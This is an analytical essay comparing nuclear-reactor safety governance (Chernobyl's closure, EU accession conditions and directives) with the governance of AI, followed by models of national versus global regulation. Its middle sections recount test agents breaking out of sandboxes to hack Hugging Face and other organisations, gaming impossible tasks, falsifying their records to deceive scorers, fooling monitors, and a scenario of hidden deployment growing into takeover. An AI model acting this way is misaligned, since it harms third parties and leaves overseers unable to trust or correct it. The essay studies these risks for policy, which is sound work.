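Chernobyl had four reactors, and two were still producing electricity in 1995. The plant was the G7's highest priority, and the G7 offered Ukraine much more money than it offered Bulgaria or Lithuania. The *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries*, which they signed with Ukraine in December 1995, set out a programme to close the plant by 2000. It listed $498 million in grants and $1.8 billion in loans, some of which still needed approval. Even this agreement recognised that responsibility for nuclear safety lay "exclusively with the operating state".

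The largest project was to finish two newer reactors elsewhere in Ukraine. NEI Magazine later put the total cost at 1.48 billion dollars. Closing Chernobyl would also put about 6,000 people out of work. The plant's director told GAO that it should stay open, and a Ukrainian minister intended to advise against closure unless the G7 paid. The United States was spending about 30 million dollars on a heating plant that workers needed to dismantle the reactors in winter. The local fire department delayed the heating plant's permits because Chernobyl's management owed the department money.

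According to Chornobyl NPP, the company that runs the site, Ukraine shut reactor 1 in November 1996 and decided in March 1999 not to restart reactor 2, which had been idle since a fire. On 7 December 2000 the EBRD approved a $215 million loan for the two new reactors, on condition that Chernobyl close permanently. Ukraine shut reactor 3, the last one operating, on 15 December.

Outside money probably brought Chernobyl's closure forward, though nobody can say by how long. Ukraine had kept old and defective reactors going for years when it needed electricity. But the plant might have closed anyway. *EBRD approves K2R4 loan*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE, argues that reactor 3 was bound to close for technical reasons and that Ukraine used the closure to extract money. The reactor had stopped for safety reasons three weeks before its official closure, and GAO says Ukraine closed reactor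 1 because it couldn't afford new parts.

The loan fell through. NEI Magazine reported that Ukraine's president called the conditions "unacceptable" in 2001, particularly a demand to raise electricity prices by about 30 per cent. Ukraine finished the two reactors in 2004, mostly without the Western money, and did not reopen Chernobyl.

### Closing reactors to join the European Union

In April 2000 GAO counted 25 Soviet-designed reactors that fell below Western standards and could not be upgraded economically. Eight of them were in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, which wanted to join the European Union. The EU made closing them a condition of entry, and all eight had shut by the end of 2009.

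| Country | Highest-risk reactors in 2000 | Main inducement to close | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 4 | EU membership | Closed in 2002 and 2006 |
| Lithuania | 2 | EU membership | Closed in 2004 and 2009 |
| Slovakia | 2 | EU membership | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |
| Ukraine | 1 | G7 grants and loans | Closed in 2000 |
| Armenia | 1 | Possible loan of about $70 million | Missed its 2004 closure date |
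| Russia | 15 | None; repair grants set no closure dates | None closed before 2016 |

All six countries belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, had promised to follow Article 6, and received Western help with repairs. Peer review and modest grants therefore cannot explain why some closed their reactors and others did not. Dependence on nuclear power does not explain it either, since Lithuania closed its reactors despite relying on them far more than Russia, which got 14 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants. The most obvious difference is what a country could gain by closing them. Russia was not seeking EU membership, and it had a large nuclear industry that could keep old reactors going.

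Lithuania and Slovakia would probably have kept their reactors running. In a 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten Lithuanian voters wanted to keep the country's last reactor open, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine, Slovakia's government decided to restart a reactor it had shut days earlier. Restarting it would have broken Slovakia's EU accession treaty, and the reactor was still off when the gas returned.

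Membership also brought much more money than the earlier grants. The EBRD opened a fund in 2001 to help Bulgaria dismantle its four reactors and cope with the loss of their electricity, and contributions had passed 1.2 billion euros by the end of 2023. The European Court of Auditors put the EU's support for all three countries at 3.8 billion euros between 1999 and 2020. We therefore cannot tell whether membership would have been enough without the money. The work also takes a long time. Lithuania first reported as a country with no operating nuclear installation in 2026, according to *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a notice from its regulator, VATESI.

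Bulgaria had a reasonable complaint about fairness. It had spent heavily on upgrading two of its four reactors and argued that they were now safe enough to keep. The EU had no binding reactor safety law for its existing members, so it was demanding more of applicants than it formally required of members.

### Binding law inside the European Union

The EU adopted its first directive on nuclear safety in 2009. It requires every member state to have a competent regulator independent of the industry, and to invite an international review of that regulator at least every ten years. After Fukushima, European governments carried out "stress tests" of their reactors and let teams from other countries check the results. In 2012 the European Commission estimated that the improvements to the EU's 132 reactors would cost between 10 and 25 billion euros.

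In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference rejected the Swiss amendment, the EU made a very similar rule binding law. New plants must be designed to avoid large or early releases of radioactive material. Regulators must use the same objective as a reference when they decide on "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones. Operators have continued to run reactors from the 1970s and 1980s under this rule, which suggests that the Swiss wording would not necessarily have forced many plants to close.

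The directive also requires member states to review one another on a chosen technical subject at least every six years. The first review covered the ageing of plants and the second covered fire protection. Unlike the worldwide convention, the directive can be enforced in court. If a state does not carry it out, the Commission can sue the state in the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine.

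Even so, the EU cannot license a reactor or order one to shut down. Its inspectors have visited nuclear plants since the early 1960s to check that nobody diverts the uranium and plutonium, but it has none who decide whether a reactor is safe to run.

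## Which AI failures could be worldwide and irreversible

A national regulator can control reactor safety partly because a reactor stays in one place and its fallout thins out with distance. Neither is true of AI software, but that doesn't mean every AI accident would be worldwide or irreversible.

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, might damage other people's computers before somebody stops it. Worse, a model might keep running where its developer cannot stop it, or people might permanently lose control of many capable systems at once. Agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, and each break-in ended within days. No developer has reported a model that it could not shut down, so claims about the two worse outcomes are forecasts.

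An accident can be worldwide without being irreversible. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and nearly all the machines were working again within two weeks. An accident can also be irreversible but local, as it would be if an AI agent wiped the only copy of one hospital's records.

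| Failure | Reach | Speed | Chance of detection | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent damages outside systems and then stops | Any computer on the internet | Hours to days | Good, but sometimes months late | Mostly, though not leaked data or deaths |
| A model keeps running where its developer cannot stop it | Any country with suitable computers | Hours to copy, perhaps weeks to become secure | Fair at first, worse as copies spread | Only by finding every copy |
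| People lose control of many capable systems for good | Worldwide | Probably months or years | Poor, if the systems run the monitoring | No |

Only the top row rests on cases that have happened.

### The break-ins of 2026

The largest incident involved OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2026 it was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents that were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

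OpenAI invited three outside researchers, who spent six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had a test task that was unintentionally impossible. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

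According to Hugging Face's own account, summarised in Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*, the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the test continue. It paused testing only after an internal service failed on 4 July, and started again three days later. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, many of the test runs had ended by the time Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July.

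According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

The news prompted Anthropic, another large American AI developer, to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left one open. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, published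 malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. The third model broke into a company's web application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In September Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 had also deleted some of its victim's records, and that an early version of another model had broken into outside systems in January. By then it had searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

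The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several of the actions nearly succeeded.

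Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. These 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had found only six such runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, but it designs most of its tests without an internet connection, so its agents had far fewer opportunities. The British figure is probably a better guide to how Mythos 5 behaved when it had a hard task and an open connection, but it doesn't generalize well to other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack, went out of bounds in one of 35 runs.

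Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that Google's model had hacked three companies. On 9 October Anthropic said that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam and later said it was unacceptable that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

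| Who ran the tests | When agents acted | When the tester found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (early Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | September |
| Anthropic (three other Claude models) | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

The BBC's Joe Tidy wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents "were secretly out of control for months before anyone noticed" (Tidy (2026), in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*). That fits Anthropic's January case but fits OpenAI's less well, because the activity that led to the attack began in May but the break-in itself went unrecognised for about a week. AISI took at most three days to notice its cases, and ended every run within an hour of the first alert. It monitored its network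 traffic during the tests, whereas Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old records.

Anthropic's July disclosure did not name the three organisations or their countries, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the harm fell in the home country, as they can for Chernobyl. At least one of these incidents crossed a border, since a British government body ran American models and the agents acted on GitHub, an American site used by programmers worldwide. The agents had no reason to prefer targets in the country where the test was run. One Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter.

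The observed harm was small. Nobody has reported a death or a long outage, and the victims were mostly companies that could change their passwords and restore their data. These incidents were closer to the faults that reactor operators report to one another than to Three Mile Island. But they show that agents can cause unintended damage in organisations that have never dealt with the developer.

### A model its developer cannot stop

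METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Whether anyone could stop such agents depends heavily on whether they are running on the developer's own computers or somewhere else.

An agent on the developer's computers would first have to gain access beyond what its task required, then start further agents that nobody had approved and keep them out of the monitoring records. The developer could still stop the agents by switching off the machines. If it did not know which ones to switch off, it might have to stop most of its research and perhaps its service to customers. That would be extremely expensive, so managers who were unsure whether anything was wrong might put it off.

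Outside the company, the agent would need a copy of the model weights and computers to run them on. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A fast business connection of one gigabit per second could carry that in a little over two hours. Running one copy would take roughly eight of the largest AI chips, which cloud companies in many countries rent out. To keep going, the model would need money or stolen computing time, and both leave traces that a bank or a cloud company might notice. But if the developer discovered the loss and shut down every machine it owned, the copy elsewhere would be unaffected. (Whether to call such an escape an accident or a diversion is a separate question.)

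METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how close the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were to this. It judged that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact information about themselves or leave the exercise unannounced, so the report may omit some unfavourable evidence.

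Monitoring was a fairly strong defence at the time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks and acted as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But an AI agent would have had to write out its plans as it went, and Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had been monitoring the researcher's notes in the same way. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models. This defence depends on models continuing to think in writing that people can read and trust.

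The events of July gave some reason to doubt that they will. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified part of their own records in about 7 per cent of the records evaluated. The falsifications were small and meant to deceive the scoring program, but human investigators were reading the same records.

Stopping the agents did not undo everything they had done, either. Axios reports that in a separate test, another OpenAI model found something earlier agents had left behind and used it to get administrator access. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts an earlier one had set up. A developer that ends a test therefore also has to find and remove whatever the agents left.

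The best evidence on the other side is that the agents in the Anthropic and AISI cases all seem to have been trying to complete a task, which gave them no obvious reason to keep running after it ended. According to Anthropic, none of the Claude models in its July cases tried to copy itself out or deliberately escape its test environment. AISI's agents had internet access but did not attack the institute's own systems.

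That is reassuring only up to a point, since an agent can never finish an impossible task. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, describes cheating projects that outlasted the agents working on them. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information that would help the rest. Cotra had expected to find only a few agents that had broken out separately. Cotra thinks frontier agents will likely be capable of setting up a hidden, persistent deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covers what agents will be able to do, which is easier to predict than what they will actually do.

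### Losing control of many systems for good

Cotra also describes how a hidden deployment might grow into a worldwide loss of control. The agents would weaken the monitoring that might expose them. The company, unaware of them, would keep buying computing power and training better models, which the agents would recruit. It would hand over more and more of its work to AI, including the design of later models, until the agents controlled the company in practice. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on the same company's systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

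This scenario requires about six steps, counting the hidden deployment. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all of them happening would be under 2 per cent. At 80 per cent for each step, it would be 26 per cent. Cotra does not estimate these probabilities, and nobody has the data to do so. The steps would also affect one another. Disabling the monitoring would make the later steps easier for the agents, while a single discovery by the company's staff could end the attempt.

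Drawing in the newer models seems to me the least certain step on the evidence so far.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they were all taking the same kind of test and had the same thing to gain. A newer model with a different task might ignore such a group or report it. Cotra replies that the group would try to shape new models to serve it, which becomes more feasible as companies let AI do more of the work of building AI.

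One reader of Cotra's essay listed ways AI systems might defeat humanity, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or a sudden coup by robots, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Another pointed out that Cotra's six months apply only to the hidden deployment, and that the rest would come later. Cotra does say that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. That describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved and does not mean a takeover is now as likely as not.

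If the whole chain did happen, the result would be worldwide because people in most countries use models from the same few companies. Being far from the developer would not protect a country, and there would be no unaffected country to send help. The result would be irreversible because the people who might have corrected the systems would no longer be able to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as a serious possibility on which experts disagree widely. The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents. It judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas.

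*Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the AI developer Anthropic, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects it in all situations and that Anthropic has failed to notice. If a model did have it, Anthropic says only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the claim that the models are not badly misaligned. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

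METR reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

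METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access, reached a similar view in November about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If METR is right that the risk was low because AI models were not yet very capable, that reassurance won't last long. Unlike a reactor with a containment building, which stays safe at full power, these models will become less safe with each improvement in capability unless alignment or monitoring improves as well.

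Some people inside the companies put the danger much higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent. Tidy quotes this as Hubinger's personal view. There is no accident record to support or refute such a figure, whereas decades of reactor operation can inform an estimate of the chance of a meltdown.

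### Reasons to expect local, correctable accidents

Several people who looked at the same incidents were less alarmed. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure of containment, and that the security practices of the past thirty years still determine how such attacks turn out. There is good evidence for this. The public software site automatically removed Claude's malicious program after about an hour, a human reviewer rejected the code in AISI's case, and Claude got into its other victims' systems through basic weaknesses they could have fixed. On this view, the remedy is better security, which any country or company can put in place for itself.

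The models were also doing roughly what their testers had asked. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* notes that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether the models were escaping on their own. All of them had been told to break into something, and they lacked safeguards that the customer versions have. OpenAI says in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

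This is a strong reason to think ordinary users' agents will rarely behave this way. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger altogether, because developers have to test their most capable models without safeguards to learn what they can do. The Chernobyl accident likewise happened during a test for which engineers had switched off safety systems.

Anthropic first favoured the less alarming interpretation, then partly abandoned it. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. According to a critic summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the letter. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was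 biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had been reckless. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same investigation offers some evidence that developers can correct such faults. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, though it could not find a single root cause. It also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Faults that monitors miss are the most likely to last, and an average improvement across known faults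 is weak evidence that these have improved too.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* acknowledges that its models acted against the aims of their tasks. The company plans to rely largely on stronger isolation, closer monitoring and further alignment training. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, argues that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. Both could be partly right, since better isolation would probably have prevented this incident but would not address whatever made hundreds of agents willing to join in.

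*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known general case that AI will bring gradual, manageable change. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly and are reluctant to trust important work to unproven systems. That would leave time to notice failures and correct them. They also argue that people can limit the power of even a very capable system by restricting its access, checking its work and keeping a way to switch it off.

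Their argument is convincing for hospitals and power stations, where a cautious manager or regulator can keep a new model away from anything it could break. It applies less well to AI companies, which give new models difficult work and extensive access before anyone else has tried them. Cotra's scenario begins inside such a company, and its early steps do not require the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Its last steps depend on governments and armies coming to rely on AI, so slow adoption would still make a complete loss of control less likely, or at least delay it.

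The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from customers in every country within minutes, which gives hosted models one advantage over reactors. Britain is among the countries considering a "kill switch" law that could compel companies to do this, though Tidy reports slow progress and doubts about whether it would work. Such a law would help against a misbehaving agent on the developer's own machines, but not against a copy running elsewhere.

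Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, expects an accident of intermediate size. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports his prediction that an AI-driven attack on energy systems will cause an enormous power failure in 2026 or 2027. Hinton thinks people could recover from it, and that it might make world leaders take the danger seriously. Cotra is less confident that another clear warning will come in time, because later agents may hide their tracks better and companies may play down what they find. Governments wrote their treaties on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, which left most of Europe able to respond, but an AI accident that people can recover from may not come before one that is irreversible.

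## Whether a national regulator has enough reason to prevent a worldwide accident

Roughly 60 per cent of the radiation dose from Chernobyl fell on the home country, which gives some support to leaving reactor safety to national governments. But if people lost control of AI systems everywhere, the country that regulated the developer would suffer about as much as any other, and its share of the total harm might be only a few per cent. A simple model shows how much risk such a country would accept.

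### How much risk suits one country

Suppose a state spends an amount s on preventing an accident. This covers everything that safety costs, including inspectors, tests and the profits companies lose by waiting. With no spending, the probability of an accident is p0. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, so the probability becomes

p = p0·e^(−ks)

where k measures how effective the spending is. The accident would do total harm H worldwide, measured in money, and the home share f of that harm would fall on the state itself. A government that cares only about its own country chooses s to minimise

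s + f·p·H

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm at home. One more dollar lowers the probability by k·p, which saves the country k·p·f·H. Setting that equal to 1 gives the risk the government accepts, and multiplying by H gives the expected harm to the whole world:

p = 1/(kfH)

p·H = 1/(kf)

A regulator that counted everyone's losses would have f = 1 and leave expected harm of 1/k. A national regulator with a home share of one half would leave twice as much. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if the harm fell evenly on everyone, an American regulator that counted only American losses would leave about 25 times as much.

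The size of the disaster, H, cancels out. A state facing a bigger disaster spends more on prevention, and in this model the extra spending lowers the probability by just enough to keep the expected harm the same. The case for national control therefore fails here because the home share is low, not because the disaster is large. If an accident would kill a hundred million people, all of them in the country that caused it, that country's regulator would have exactly the right incentive to prevent it.

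The following figures use an assumed p0 of 10 per cent and an assumed k of 1 per $10 billion, which means that each $10 billion of spending removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk.

| Total harm | Home share | Safety spending | Accident probability | Expected world harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 100% | $46 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 50% | $39 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
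| $10 trillion | 4% | $14 billion | 2.5% | $250 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 100% | $92 billion | 0.001% | $10 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 50% | $85 billion | 0.002% | $20 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 4% | $60 billion | 0.025% | $250 billion |

When 50 per cent of the harm falls at home, the state spends $7 billion less than a regulator acting for everyone would, and expected harm is $10 billion higher, so the world's net loss is only about $3 billion. The defence of national control therefore holds up fairly well for an accident with Chernobyl's home share, at least if the government pursues its country's interests competently. When the home share is 4 per cent, the state spends $32 billion less but expected harm is $240 billion higher, a net loss of about $208 billion.

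The model assumes that the state spends something on safety, but if k·f·p0·H is less than 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and the state spends nothing. In the example, a country with a 4 per cent home share would spend nothing to prevent an accident that did less than $2.5 trillion of harm worldwide, whereas a regulator acting for everyone would start spending at $100 billion. National regulators would therefore do nothing to prevent mid-sized worldwide accidents.

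The size of the disaster, H, cancels only because of the shape of the risk curve. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same curve but adds a part of the risk that no spending can remove. Expected harm from that part grows with H, but it is the same under either regulator, so the difference between them does not change. If halving the risk always meant doubling the budget, expected harm would grow with the square root of H. The American regulator would then leave five times as much expected harm as a regulator acting for everyone, instead of 25 times as much, though the home share would still determine that ratio.

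The home share also depends on which kind of harm is counted. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the harm were mainly lost income, its home share would be nearer 25 per cent and the multiple would be four. A government can also choose to count harm to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Biden administration included such harm in the cost it assigned to carbon emissions, which affected rules on power plants and fuel efficiency. But the next government can reverse such a choice.

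### What a country gains by racing

The calculation so far includes only the money spent on safety, but careful testing also takes time, and a country that waits may lose its lead. Suppose each dollar spent on safety also costs the country g dollars of advantage over its rivals. The state then minimises (1 + g)s + f·p·H, and expected world harm rises to (1 + g)/(kf). If g is 1, the American regulator leaves 50 times as much expected harm as a regulator for everyone. A regulator for everyone would mostly ignore g, since any lead one country loses goes to another.

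In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expect this pressure to discourage states from regulating AI adequately, and note that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. A government may also believe that the world will be safer if it builds the most powerful systems first. It might be right, but its rivals can believe the same about themselves.

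*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to separate the effect of wanting the prize from the effect of ignoring other people's losses. It models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. The model's inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are illustrations, not estimates.

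If the contest for the prize is removed first, over 90 per cent of the gap between those two probabilities closes. The contest's average share of the gap over both orders of removal is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is only 25 per cent. The model concerns companies, but if states behave similarly, much of the problem would remain even if a rule made each government count foreign losses.

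This is partly an argument for national regulation, because one government can impose the same speed limit on every company within its borders and so end the race between them. The United States has not done so. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or speed limit. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow them down.

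A national speed limit does not bind foreign companies, however. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. This is because the cap slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A national regulator that enforced such a cap, as its law required, could therefore make everyone less safe.

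In the same model, a leading country could pause briefly to be careful without losing its lead. The follower gets about 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's ideas, but it has fewer of them left to use as the gap closes, so it would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

If the danger is great enough, rivals may slow down without anyone forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share the risk of a common disaster. When disaster risk and the other stakes are low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high levels only restraint is. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their systems can do until release, and governments would have at least as much reason to hide military AI.

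People may not respond to danger as sensibly as the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The competition itself drove their choices, especially early aggressive moves and rivals' responses. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it counts against the idea that a larger H will automatically make competitors careful.

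### When the first accident is the last

A regulator does not know p0 in advance. If it believes that an unregulated technology carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster when the true figure is 10 per cent, it will spend too little, and the remaining risk will be ten times what it intended. Reactor accidents such as Fukushima have exposed some mistakes of this kind, which regulators and operators could then correct. After an irreversible AI accident, nobody could correct the estimate.

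The loss of learning is a reason for any regulator to be more cautious than its best estimate suggests, and to learn as much as possible from small failures. It is not in itself a reason for international control, because a world regulator with the same mistaken belief would be in the same position. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them draw on nuclear power and aviation for ways to report accidents and near misses, and one recommends that developers decide beforehand which events they must report. A national government can require all of this. But other countries cannot learn from a near miss that one country keeps secret, and there may be few near misses to learn from.

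The finality of a worldwide accident also weakens one of the better arguments for national control, which is that it lets governments try different approaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with lost sovereignty and slow negotiations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes US states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI law.

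Regulatory experiments by individual countries work well when a failure mostly hurts the country that tried it and others can copy the successes. This is true of rules on privacy, biased hiring software and many other harms from AI. If a failure would be worldwide and final, a bad experiment would also harm other countries, and nobody could use the result.

### Ten regulators and ten chances of error

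Even a regulator with perfect incentives sometimes approves something dangerous. Suppose each national regulator has a 2 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n regulators makes one is

1 − 0.98^n

which is about 4 per cent for two regulators and 18 per cent for ten. Ten mistakes by reactor regulators would cause ten separate accidents, mostly harming the countries responsible, so a country with a good regulator would still be fairly safe. But if any single mistake can cause a worldwide AI accident, every country faces the full 18 per cent. This is why Ho and colleagues argue that national regulation may fail to control AI risks even within the country that adopts it.

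In practice, regulators' mistakes are not fully independent. Regulators that rely on the same research and tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the combined figure closer to 2 per cent. On the other hand, they will differ in quality, and developers may prefer the most lenient. Shulman and Thornley add that, other things being equal, the people who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead.

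Adding regulators increases the risk only when each supervises a different developer. If two regulators both had to approve the same system and their errors were independent, both would miss the danger only 0.04 per cent of the time. If an international inspector checked each of ten national regulators and missed one mistake in fifty, the combined risk would fall from 18 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. A single world regulator that replaced all ten would still have a 2 per cent chance of error. By this calculation, an international check on national regulators is safer than a world body that replaces them, provided the inspectors do their own tests and don't just read the national regulator's report.

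### The case for national control

The best reply to the home-share model is that the threat of its own destruction gives a country enough reason to be careful, whatever happens elsewhere. Twenty-five times a very small risk may still be very small. If an accident would kill everyone on Earth, and each life is valued at $10 million, the figure Jones gives as typical of American policy, the total harm is about $80,000 trillion.

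If $10 billion removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk, the American regulator accepts about a 3 in a million chance of a worldwide accident, and a regulator acting for everyone accepts 1 in 8 million. The expected number of deaths is 25,000 under the American regulator and 1,000 under the global one. Few people would start a difficult treaty negotiation over that difference. But if the same reduction in risk costs $1 trillion, the expected deaths rise to 2.5 million and 100,000. The case for national control therefore depends heavily on how much AI safety costs, which nobody knows yet.

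Jones calculates that a society that gives no weight to future generations should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, if that risk is 1 per cent and half of it can be removed. The average across ten million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1 per cent, although in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner who took everyone into account would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption each year, even on the most optimistic experts' view of the risk. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but self-interest alone can justify very large sums.

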